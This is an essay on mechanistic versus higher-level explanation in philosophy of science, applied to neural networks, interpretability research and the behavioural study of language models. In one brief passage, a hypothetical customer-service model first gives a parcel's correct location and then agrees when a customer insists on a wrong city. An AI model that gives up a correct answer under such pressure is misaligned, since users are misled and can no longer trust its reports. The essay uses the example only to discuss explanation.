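Critics have attacked the argument in two places. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* traces the dispute to a disagreement about what a task is. If what kind of task something is does not depend on any mechanism, then analysing the task is a separate kind of explanation. For example, arithmetic requires anything that adds numbers column by column to carry, whatever it is made of. *Psychology and Neuroscience* (2022) objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with reasons about what they ought to be. Even if a good functional analysis ought to lead eventually to a mechanism, it does not follow that the analyses psychologists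 now give are sketches of mechanisms.

### How much detail

A more serious difficulty for mechanists is that the same system has many true mechanistic descriptions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, starts from the textbook explanation of why a neuron releases signalling molecules at one end when such molecules reach the other. The arriving molecules open channels in the cell's membrane, charged particles rush in, and a change in voltage travels along the cell until it triggers the release. Franklin-Hall then describes three other models of the same neuron:

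- A model with irrelevant steps mentions a slight vibration of the membrane, which always occurs when the molecules arrive but has no effect on the release.
- A model with odd parts cuts the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- A model with too much detail follows every atom.

All three describe organised parts and give the correct inputs and outputs, and the descriptions in terms of quarter-neurons and atoms also give the correct causes. But no biologist would accept any of them in place of the textbook explanation.

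Craver has proposed several tests for a genuine component. Scientists should be able to detect it in more than one way and manipulate it to change other things. It should exist under normal conditions and have stable properties. Scientists should also be able to change what the whole does by changing the component, and change what the component does by activating the whole. Franklin-Hall argues that these tests do not exclude quarter-neurons. If any degree of stability is enough, quarter-neurons pass the stability test. Mechanists could insist on the most stable parts available, but that would also rule out proteins and cell membranes, which break down easily, and leave only the parts that physicists study. Franklin-Hall considers an intermediate standard, that a part's relevant properties be at least as stable as the behaviour they help to explain. Quarter-neurons meet that standard too,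 though mechanists might still find a better one.

Some mechanists advise explaining a behaviour only by the parts one level down. But we can't identify that level without already knowing which parts are genuine components. Franklin-Hall adds that if describing a system's parts improves an explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it further, so mechanists need to justify stopping after one level.

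Neural networks illustrate the problem. A language model with 40 layers can be divided into four blocks of ten. Each block changes the state of the next, and researchers can intervene on any of them. A description of the four blocks is true and causal, but it barely explains why the model completed a sentence with "Paris". A record of every multiplication in every neuron would also name parts and activities, but it would be too detailed to help anyone understand the answer.

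Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanists' account is "a story half-told", not that it is wrong. Siegel and Craver themselves list the right level for a constitutive explanation among the open questions. The objection is compatible with the view that mechanisms explain behaviour, but it implies that a true account of a network's parts may still be a poor explanation.

### Neural networks as mechanisms

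Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, because programmers do not choose what the parts of a trained network do. They recommend three steps from the life sciences: breaking an ability into simpler ones (*decomposition*), finding the parts responsible for each (*localisation*), and putting the system back together to test the account (*recomposition*).

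Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons seemed to respond to curves. The researchers sorted neurons in the first five layers into families by generating images that activated each one strongly, then traced the connections back towards the input. Neurons that responded to striped patterns fed neurons that responded to lines, which fed the curve detectors. The circuit had about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences were enough to describe what it did.

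The curve detectors might have been responding to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves. The neurons responded regardless of colour or whether the shape was filled in. The researchers also set the weights of a blank network by hand, following their account, and it responded to images much as the original did. This shows that the organisation they described is enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way comes mainly from tracing its connections.

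InceptionV1's outward behaviour is to label images, and a part of it detects curves. In Craver's terms, the study explained a component by its own components. It did not explain how detecting curves contributes to a label such as "bicycle".

Kästner and Crook describe another case that began with outward behaviour. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, misclassified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

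A strict mechanist might deny that a neural network is a mechanism. The network is a mathematical object, and the computer that runs it usually has no separate physical part for each neuron. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, replies that descriptions of networks that leave out the physical details can count as mechanism sketches in Piccinini and Craver's sense. A mechanism's parts can also be defined by their functions, as in a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Rabiza accepts that this approach usually misses effects that depend on the hardware.

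Rabiza also discusses a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic broke the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. The researchers could choose the number of features, and a smaller number gave a coarser picture. Rabiza sees this as an advantage, because developers and ordinary users need different amounts of detail. But because researchers choose the number, the method itself does not determine how much detail an explanation needs, which was Franklin-Hall's complaint.

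Williams and colleagues think that different purposes call for different decompositions of a system. Researchers already use behaviour to measure the effects of their interventions, but Williams and colleagues argue that they have overlooked other ways it can help them find mechanisms. They borrow the philosopher William Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up": at the parts, at how the parts are organised, and at the setting in which the whole system works. Studying behaviour can reveal new things to explain, and it can narrow down the possible mechanisms, especially if researchers look at unusual inputs and patterns of failure. For example, someone who says that 27 plus 35 is 52 has probably added the columns separately and forgotten to carry, which a test score alone would not show.

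### Choosing what to look for

Hu and colleagues set out principles for getting from observations to a mechanism, drawing on mistakes that neuroscientists have made and corrected. They begin with a general warning that results depend on how researchers measure. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Five further principles follow:

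1. Treat the choice of explanatory object as a hypothesis. The object might be a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. Many areas of the human visual system carry information about what kind of thing a person is looking at, but only some of it predicts how the person will classify the thing.
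3. Distinguish making a difference from having a particular role. If researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down. After permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers.
4. Work out how the roles fit together. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time for the movement. This suggests that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.
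5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and different versions of the system, and then reconsider the choice of object.

The first principle bears most directly on levels. Hu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave good results. A good method for studying single neurons will find interesting neurons, but the computation may be spread across many others. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the remaining neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. Yet in some artificial networks, changing single neurons with a recognisable meaning changed the network's behaviour. Since neither single neurons nor larger patterns are always the right object to study, Hu and colleagues recommend testing a proposed object against the levels next to it.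 If a single neuron looks important, for example, researchers can check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population.

This makes Franklin-Hall's question partly empirical. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. If the question is what such models have in common, the algorithm is therefore a better thing to study than any particular component. But a way of dividing models into parts can be stable across models and still be too coarse, since every 40-layer model can be divided into four blocks of ten layers.

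Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to say precisely what they want to explain, which helps when an explanation divides a network into coarse parts. In a typical Pizza network, which adds two numbers, the score for the right answer depends partly on how far apart the numbers are. Explaining that pattern requires saying what each half of the network does to the numbers. Saying only that the first half prepares them and the second half combines them may seem enough if the only fact to explain is that the network gives the right answers.

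## The view that higher-level explanations stand on their own

Economists can explain, without using physics, why worn coins stay in circulation while people hoard good ones. Many philosophers think that such an explanation is complete as it is. Robertson and Wilson report that it has gradually become orthodox to hold that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. The classic defence of this idea is Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). The special sciences are all the sciences except basic physics.

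### Fodor's argument

Fodor accepts *token physicalism*, the claim that every event any science talks about is a physical event. If Anna pays for a coffee, her payment is some particular physical event, such as coins moving across a counter. Reductionism goes further and claims that each kind of event in a special science also matches a kind of event in physics. Fodor argues that token physicalism does not imply reductionism, and that reductionism is probably false:

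1. Suppose a special science has a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce it to physics, we need a physical law that P₁ events bring about P₂ events. We also need "bridge laws" stating that an event is S₁ if and only if it is P₁, and S₂ if and only if it is P₂.
2. Bridge laws must link kinds to kinds. A kind, roughly, is a category that appears in a science's laws. Many things have moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such things, so they are not a kind.
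3. Gresham's law states that bad money drives out good, which makes it a law about monetary exchange. People have made monetary exchanges with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques.
4. A physical description that covered all these exchanges would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". It would also have to cover every form of money that people could invent. Physics almost certainly has no law about the things on that list.
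5. Gresham's law therefore has no counterpart among the laws of physics, even though every single exchange is a physical event.

Unlike List's counting argument, which is about what a lower-level language can express, Fodor's argument is about which categories appear in laws. Even if physicists could describe every physical state that realises a higher-level category, Fodor argues, those states together would not form a physical kind, because no law of physics groups them together.

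Fodor denies that a statement connecting the two lists is a law, even when it is true. If every item on the list for S₁ leads to some item on the list for S₂, then "any of these leads to one of those" is true, and a reductionist might call it a law. Fodor accepts as laws that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates and that friction produces heat, but not that "sunlight on green plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat".

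Fodor's account also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. Some unusual physical form of S₁ may fail to lead to S₂. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they could no longer say anything about money in general.

This view is compatible with looking for mechanisms. Fodor thinks the real purpose of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of a special science, which is close to what the mechanists want. But events may conform to the same law through different mechanisms in different cases, and then no single mechanism explains the law.

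Fodor admits that reductionism could turn out to be true, since the question is empirical. He saw progress in computer simulation as one threat to it, because a computer might fall under psychological kinds without having any neurons. Language models now provide some evidence on this point. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that anyone trying to understand how language works, in a brain or in a language model, has to use ideas from linguistics or reinvent them. For example, they have studied models using garden-path sentences, which lead a reader to expect the wrong structure ("The horse raced past the barn fell"). If they are right, the same grammatical kinds apply to systems with very different parts. They concede, though, that the grammatical structures inside models do not always generalise as people's seem to.

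### Jade and emeralds

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, contends that Fodor's argument undermines its own conclusion. If pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, then, as a matter of law, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in one of those three states. Fodor says that such a mixed list is unfit for laws, and Kim asks why pain would then be any more fit for them.

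Kim draws a comparison with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. So "jade is green" is not *projectible*, meaning that the cases observed so far do not support predictions about the next one as they should for a law. We can also describe emeralds with an "or", as African or non-African, but this does not undermine predictions about emeralds, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

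Kim thinks pain may be like jade. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, this is because of how human brains are wired and gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians. There could be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptile pain, but no single science of pain.

Neural networks include cases of both sorts. Two adding networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are like African and non-African emeralds, since relabelling the neurons turns one into the other. So the enormous number of possible orders is no reason to think addition is a mixed kind. Lžičař's table and rule are more like jadeite and nephrite. Someone who has studied only tables might conclude that a small change to an adding system usually spoils just one answer, and would be wrong about every system that uses the rule.

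Fodor can answer that even very different things share countless properties, and that laws may connect some of those properties. Training pushes networks with different internals towards the same outputs, which gives some reason to expect such laws to hold across networks. It gives less reason to expect the networks to agree on inputs unlike their training data, or after damage. Kim's challenge therefore has no general answer, and researchers have to check each generalisation across the systems it is supposed to cover.

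### The exclusion argument

Kim also objects that even if higher-level kinds are good kinds, they may never cause anything. Suppose a company sets up a language model to help customers in English only. A customer asks in French where a parcel is, and the model declines to help. The obvious explanation is that the request was in a foreign language.

The language is a fact about the request, but Kim's argument concerns states of the system itself. So let M be the model's state of having classified the request as foreign. Many patterns of activation would count as M, and on this occasion the pattern was P. To keep chance out of it, assume that the model always prints its most probable word. The argument then runs as follows:

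1. M is not the same state as P, because the model could be in M with a different pattern.
2. M supervenes on the activations, so any model with these weights and pattern P is in M.
3. P was sufficient for the refusal.
4. If a state is sufficient for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. Therefore M did not cause the refusal.

In Kim's original version, M is a mental state and P is a brain state. Premise 3 rests on the *causal closure* of the physical world, which implies that if a mental state causes a behaviour, some physical state is also sufficient for that behaviour. For a neural network, premise 3 is hard to deny, because the weights and activations determine the output probabilities.

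The argument applies so widely that it would show that monkeys never reach for fruit because they intend to, and that no network gives the right sum because it follows the Clock procedure. One reply is to reject premise 1 and identify M with P, but anyone who accepts multiple realisability cannot make it. Most of the debate has therefore been about premise 4, the exclusion principle.

### Causes as difference-makers

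The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's redness seems to have caused the peck. If anything, "red" is a better explanation than "scarlet", which suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson patch. But the exclusion principle implies that the redness was not a cause, because the patch's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck and its being red supervenes on its being scarlet. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more.

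List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a test. F makes a difference to G if and only if two conditions hold:

- In all relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present.
- In all relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose that the customer-service model declines every foreign request and nothing else. Three possible causes of the refusal then compare as follows.

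| Possible cause | Does the model always decline when it is present? | Does the model never decline when it is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| The model received a request | No, it answers requests in English | Yes |
| The model classified the request as foreign | Yes | Yes |
| The activations had exactly pattern P | Yes | No, a request in German gives a different pattern and the same refusal |

Only the classification passes both tests. Receiving a request is too general, and pattern P is too specific.

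List and Menzies also discuss an experiment in which the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate. If another sequence with the same rates would have led to the same reach, then the monkey's intention made the difference, rather than the exact sequence. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the reach would have been the same. The program was wrong about a third of the time, so the timing of individual firings could still matter.

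List and Menzies then restate the exclusion principle in terms of difference-making, as the claim that no effect can have both a higher-level and a lower-level difference-maker. They show that whether this is true depends on the system. It is true in the customer-service model, but it counts against Kim, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. They call this *downwards exclusion*, and it occurs when the higher-level relation is *realisation-insensitive*, meaning that the effect would still have followed if the higher-level state had taken a different lower-level form. The relation would be realisation-sensitive if the model would have answered given a slightly different pattern that still classified the request as foreign. M and P could then both be difference-makers, and the restated principle would be false.

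This reply works only if causes are difference-makers. Some philosophers think instead that a cause is whatever produces its effect. On that view, a bullet that kills someone is the cause of death even if a second bullet would have struck a moment later. Likewise, P can be the cause of a refusal even if other patterns would also have led to one. McDonnell (2016) argues that the demand for proportionality is a fault in difference-making accounts of causation, and that anyone who wants to protect the special sciences from the exclusion argument should find another defence.

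### When further detail makes no difference

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, avoids much of this dispute by treating proportionality as a standard for explanations and not as a condition for causes. On this view, the scarlet colour caused the pigeon to peck, and so did the red colour. But "red" is the better explanation because it gives more information about when the pigeon would and would not have pecked.

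Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that this standard favours the wrong explanations. A list of every shade, with whether the pigeon pecks at it, would contain all the information that "it saw red" gives, in finer detail, so the standard seems to give no reason to prefer the higher-level explanation. The standard also seems to favour explanations that are far too general. If tickling the pigeon or stimulating its brain also makes it peck, then "it saw red, or someone tickled it, or someone stimulated its brain" covers more cases than "it saw red", but is hardly a better explanation of this peck.

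Woodward answers the point about generality by distinguishing one variable from several. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon without showing it anything red, and a blindfold blocks the effect of colour but not of tickling. An explanation that combines these causes into one variable leaves out those facts, so it is less informative than one that treats them separately.

On the point about detail, Woodward concedes a good deal. The complete list of shades is as good an explanation as "red", so proportionality allows us to use the coarser term but does not force us to. What justifies the coarser term is *conditional irrelevance*. Let E be the outcome, X a higher-level variable and Y the lower-level detail. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

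- some interventions on X change E;
- some interventions on Y change E;
- once X is fixed, no intervention on Y that is consistent with that value of X changes E.

When all three conditions hold, X "screens off" Y from E. In the customer-service model, X is whether the model classifies the request as foreign, Y is the exact pattern of activations, and E is whether the model declines. Changing the activations can turn a refusal into an answer, but only by changing the classification.

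Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realisability. Suppose that 1,000 patterns count as classifying a request as foreign, and that 990 of them lead to a refusal and ten to an answer. The classification is multiply realisable, as it would be with just two patterns. But the exact pattern is not conditionally irrelevant, because it can still affect whether the model refuses once the classification is fixed. Woodward allows for near misses like this, where the detail is irrelevant in almost all cases or within a normal range. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas screen off the positions and speeds of its molecules in all but rare arrangements.

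The choice of higher-level variable also matters. Suppose X is the language of the request, as it would be in a purely behavioural explanation. A researcher can leave the French request in place and overwrite the model's activations with those from an English request, much as in the experiment with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. If the model then answers, the language of the request has not screened off the activations. In everyday use, where the activations vary only because the requests do, "it declines foreign requests" may need no further detail. When researchers intervene inside the model, that explanation does need more detail, and a description of an internal state, such as the classification, has a better chance of standing on its own.

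How much detail an explanation needs also depends on the outcome being explained. The classification may settle whether the model declines but not whether its refusal begins with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". To explain the choice of word, we may need more detail about the activations.

Woodward claims only that a higher-level explanation is no worse than a complete lower-level one would be if we had both, and that it has the advantage of being one we can actually give. An explanation that existed only in principle did not help the physicist Richard Feynman understand superconductivity. In the mid-1950s he said that he did not understand why it occurred, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved.

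But our need for a simpler explanation does not guarantee that there is one. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff point out that we can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks only because large-scale behaviour happens to be separate from small-scale detail. Where it isn't, no small set of higher-level variables is enough to explain the behaviour. Woodward expects the separation to be partial in many cases, and thinks that facts about neurons probably matter to much of psychology even when the psychological facts are fixed. An explanation that combines the two would then be better than a purely psychological one. In *Autonomy generalised*, Robertson (2021) likewise defines autonomy so that it can be partial, with some lower-level details mattering and others not.

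### Beliefs without inner sentences

People use beliefs and desires to explain one another's behaviour, and increasingly that of AI systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such explanations without assuming anything about what a belief looks like inside the system. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. With a chess computer, for example, they work as follows:

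- In the *physical stance*, we predict its next move from its circuits and the laws of physics.
- In the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its designers intended and predict the move from the program's rules.
- In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. If it wants to win and believes that its queen is under attack, it will probably move or protect its queen.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, even if nothing inside it corresponds to each belief. He gives the example of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to the program's opponents, but no line of code stated that rule, and the tendency was the combined effect of many other rules.

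Dennett argues that such beliefs are *real patterns*, not just useful fictions. A pattern is real, in his sense, if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data. Suppose that a picture consists of 900 dots in black and white stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. Saying "stripes, except for these nine dots" is much quicker than listing the colour of every dot, so the stripes are real despite the errors. If a coin toss had decided the colour of each dot, no description would be likely to be much shorter than the full list, and there would be no pattern.

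Because patterns can contain errors, two observers may find different ones in the same behaviour. They might credit the same person with different beliefs and each make a few wrong predictions, though not the same ones. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which observer is right.

Representationalists find this hard to accept. They hold that believing it is raining means having an internal state that means "it is raining" and plays a certain part in reasoning and action. Fodor held such a view and thought that these inner representations have a sentence-like structure. His view is consistent with his case against reduction, because very different physical states could be representations with the same meaning.

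A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block supports the representationalists. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an unimaginably large table. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict its replies very well, yet few people would say the machine has beliefs. Dennett's supporters can reply that our intuitions about the machine count for little because no such table could be built. But the case does show that a system could pass Dennett's test for belief without having beliefs in the ordinary sense.

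### Looking for beliefs inside AI systems

Chalmers proposes looking for something like beliefs and desires in the internals of AI systems, a programme he calls *propositional interpretability*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a 50% probability.

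Much current research looks for concepts in a network, and Chalmers argues that this is not enough. If researchers find that a network's concepts of killing and of people are both active, they still don't know whether it represents killing people as something to do or as something to avoid. They also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, because it matters a great deal whether a system believes that banks often deny loans to some group of people or has that as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

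Philosophers had already studied a similar problem about people, known as radical interpretation. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know all the physical facts about the person, including those about the brain. A behavioural researcher who has only a model's outputs is in the position of Davidson's interpreter, while a mechanistic researcher who also has its weights and activations is closer to Lewis's.

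Chalmers's programme covers "generalised" attitudes, which require neither inner sentences nor a mind. They can include map-like representations and the states of very simple systems. For example, a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Researchers may also find belief and desire too crude for AI systems and replace them with more precise categories.

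A thought log would be a higher-level description that researchers arrive at by studying a model's internals. It would leave out most of what happens in the network, so Woodward's test would still apply to explanations based on it. Suppose the log for the customer-service model records that it believes the parcel is in Lyon and aims to answer truthfully, and the model tells a customer that the parcel is in Lyon. These attitudes explain the answer without further detail if no change to the activations that leaves the attitudes fixed would make the model name a different city. The customer then insists that the parcel is in Paris, and the model agrees. If that depends on a feature of the activations that the log leaves out, the log explains why the model first said "Lyon" but not why it later agreed with the customer. How far an explanation stands on its own is therefore a matter of fact and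 of degree, and it can differ between two replies in the same conversation.

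## The behavioural science of language models

If some higher-level explanations need no lower-level detail, the study of what models do might have explanations of its own. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that such a science already exists. They regard varying prompts (the text given to a model) and observing the outputs as behavioural science.

Proponents of a behavioural science of language models distinguish it from prompt engineering. A company that tries hundreds of prompts and keeps whichever gives the best summaries learns what works, but not why. A researcher who claims that adding "let's think step by step" makes models better at maths is doing science, because other people can test the claim and might find it false.

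That claim held up for the models of 2022, and developers later trained models, such as OpenAI's o1, to reason in text before answering. Researchers had found the ability by trying out prompts, not by examining weights. Holtzman and Tan think research on internals has so far mostly confirmed what people already suspected. In some cases it has followed up a discovery about behaviour. For example, researchers noticed that models copy patterns from earlier in a text, and only later described the attention heads involved.

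Critics object that prompts are brittle, since a small change in wording can change a model's answers drastically. Holtzman and Tan reply that this is a problem for engineers but gives scientists more to study. If a misplaced comma halves a model's accuracy at maths, that is a fact about the model, and researchers can test it by rerunning the same model with only the comma changed. Still, a regularity that depends on one comma in one model explains very little. Holtzman and Tan's better examples are methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which have worked across many families of large models.

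### Machine behaviour and machine psychology

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, proposed that scientists study AI systems as biologists study animals. They adapted four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animal behaviour. For a driverless car that overtakes aggressively, the questions might be:

- Mechanism: what in the car's sensors and software makes it overtake?
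- Development: how did it acquire the habit, for example from which training data?
- Function: what keeps the habit in use, such as passengers who like short journeys?
- Evolution: which earlier designs and decisions did the car inherit it from?

Only the question about mechanism requires looking inside the car, so a science of behaviour can explain a good deal without describing internals. But the mechanists are still right that a regularity cannot explain itself. The training data or the passengers' tastes explain the overtaking, and neither is a description of the car's behaviour.

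Some behaviour also arises from interactions between machines. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of flash crashes, in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices suddenly collapse. Someone who studied the internal workings of only one program could easily miss the cause.

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, proposed giving language models the kinds of experiment that psychologists give people, to discover patterns in their behaviour that benchmark scores do not show. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review such experiments on whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In a classic test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". People who understand false beliefs expect her to think that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, gave the right answer.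 Tomer Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and the model often failed to take into account that she could see the popcorn.

Ullman concluded that models of that time probably did not represent other people's beliefs. When later researchers spelled out in the prompt what a transparent bag lets someone see, many of the errors disappeared. This suggests that the models struggled partly with transparent bags, not only with beliefs. These experiments used only inputs and outputs, but together they narrowed the possible explanations.

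Tests designed for people can easily mislead when the subject is a machine. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) lists several problems, including that the test may have appeared in a model's training data and that the model lacks the experience the test assumes. It recommends combining behavioural experiments with research on models' internals.

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) say they think most research on deep learning repeats the mistake of behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain what people do by stimulus and response alone. Behaviourism could not explain, for example, how children learn language, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations. But a behavioural science need not be behaviourist. Rahwan and colleagues include mechanism among their four questions, and Holtzman and Tan want researchers to use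 prompting to help decide where to look in a model's internals.

### A prediction from training

Ku and colleagues offer a more ambitious kind of behavioural explanation at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. Engineers choose a language model's training objective and write it down, whereas nobody chose the problem that the human mind solves. For most of training, the objective is to predict the next token of a text. Ku and colleagues therefore propose to start from the objective and work out how the model will behave.

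Their leading example comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested models including GPT-4. They predicted that a model trained on next-token prediction would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time if it was 29, a number that people write less often. When decoding a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, its accuracy was 51% if the message was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words.

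The reasoning behind the prediction uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a list has 29 letters, a model's attempt to count them gives odds of two to one for 29 over 30, and 30 appears in text five times as often as 29. Multiplying the two gives odds of five to two in favour of 30, so the model answers "30". If the list instead has 30 letters and the count favours 30 by two to one, the odds become ten to one and the model is right. Favouring the more common number is sensible when predicting text, but it makes the model miscount the 29-letter list.

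OpenAI trained o1 differently, using reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version and found the same effect. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also did better on probable answers in three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words.

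Earlier models had also done worse on rare versions of common tasks, and o1 had improved a lot on these. It could form an acronym from the second letters of words almost as well as from the first letters, with 99.9% accuracy against 100%, but it wrote far more reasoning for the second-letter version. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by starting every word with the same letter, o1 did much better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

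These results date from 2024 and do not settle how strong the effect is in the far more capable models of 2026. Accuracy alone might not reveal the effect, because a model can get nearly every answer right and still need more work for the unusual cases, as happened with the acronyms.

### Whether the objective explains the errors

A fact can predict something without explaining it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. If training on next-token prediction explains GPT-4's errors, and doesn't merely predict them, a model trained differently should make different errors.

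The tests on GPT-4 did not vary its training, so they provide only indirect evidence of its effects. The result for 29 and 30 could have another cause, since people also prefer round numbers when they estimate the size of a crowd, without having been trained to predict the next word. The cipher result is more convincing, because a preference for round numbers cannot explain why probable sentences are easier to decode. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often certain answers appear, and check whether their errors differ accordingly.

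The comparison with o1 comes a little closer, since o1 was trained differently and the effect of rare tasks was weaker. But OpenAI did not publish the details of the training, and much else may have changed between the models. McCoy and colleagues conclude that anyone who explains a model by its training must account for every kind of training it has had.

The objective is also only part of the explanation. "Predict the next token" implies that 30 is easier than 29 only if 30 is more common in the training text. *Embers of Autoregression* therefore counts the training data and the network's architecture as parts of the problem a model has to solve.

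Together, all three parts explain why a tendency arose, but not how the model produces it. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the effect in o1. The model might favour probable text whenever it writes, including in its reasoning, or it might compare several lines of reasoning and favour those that lead to a probable answer. Both are consistent with the training objective, so deciding between them requires further evidence about the mechanism.

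Davies and Khakzar point out a further ambiguity, since Marr's levels can apply to either the training process or the resulting network. For training, the problem is to predict text, and the algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights. For the trained network, the problem may be to count letters, and the algorithm is whatever steps it has learned for doing so. GPT-4's answer of "30" was a good solution to the problem of predicting text, but it was the wrong count. Ku and colleagues use the text-prediction problem to explain failures at tasks like counting.

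Keller and Eisenmann note that people have often failed to predict what models could do, even when they knew the models' objective, data and architecture. They also reject the argument that a simple objective can produce only simple processing. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships.

### Where behaviour belongs in Marr's scheme

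Researchers who use Marr's levels disagree about where to put behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) treats behaviour and the computational level as one, as does *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the framework for assessing AI consciousness. Holtzman and Tan think that prompting is most informative at the computational level and research on internals at the implementation level, and that the two approaches meet at the algorithmic level.

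Ku and colleagues use behavioural experiments at both the computational and the algorithmic level. In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 how likely various events were, and how likely they were not to happen. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they often didn't. This experiment compares the model's answers with an ideal solution, so Ku and colleagues place it at the computational level.

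Another experiment tested models that take both images and text. When several objects shared features, the models sometimes combined the features wrongly. For instance, a model shown a red square and a blue circle might report a red circle. People make the same mistake when they have to take in many objects at once. Ku and colleagues infer that the models represent colour and shape separately and process several objects in parallel. These claims concern representations and steps, so the experiment belongs to the algorithmic level.

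Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate an observation from the conclusion drawn from it. "The model reported a red circle" describes behaviour, whereas "The model processes several objects in parallel" is a claim about its algorithm, even if all the evidence for it is behavioural. *From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts descriptions, so it puts all behaviour on one level, while Ku and colleagues sort investigations by their aim, so behavioural methods appear on two levels.

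The word "behavioural" can refer to a source of evidence instead of a level of explanation. Psychologists have long used it this way. They time people's responses to "a canary can sing" and "a canary can fly" to learn how memory links canaries with birds and birds with flying. Ku and colleagues describe a similar test for language models. When asked directly whether women are bad managers, GPT-4 advised against stereotypes. But when researchers asked it to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. Both results are behavioural, but the researchers used the second to study associations that the model's direct answers did not reveal.

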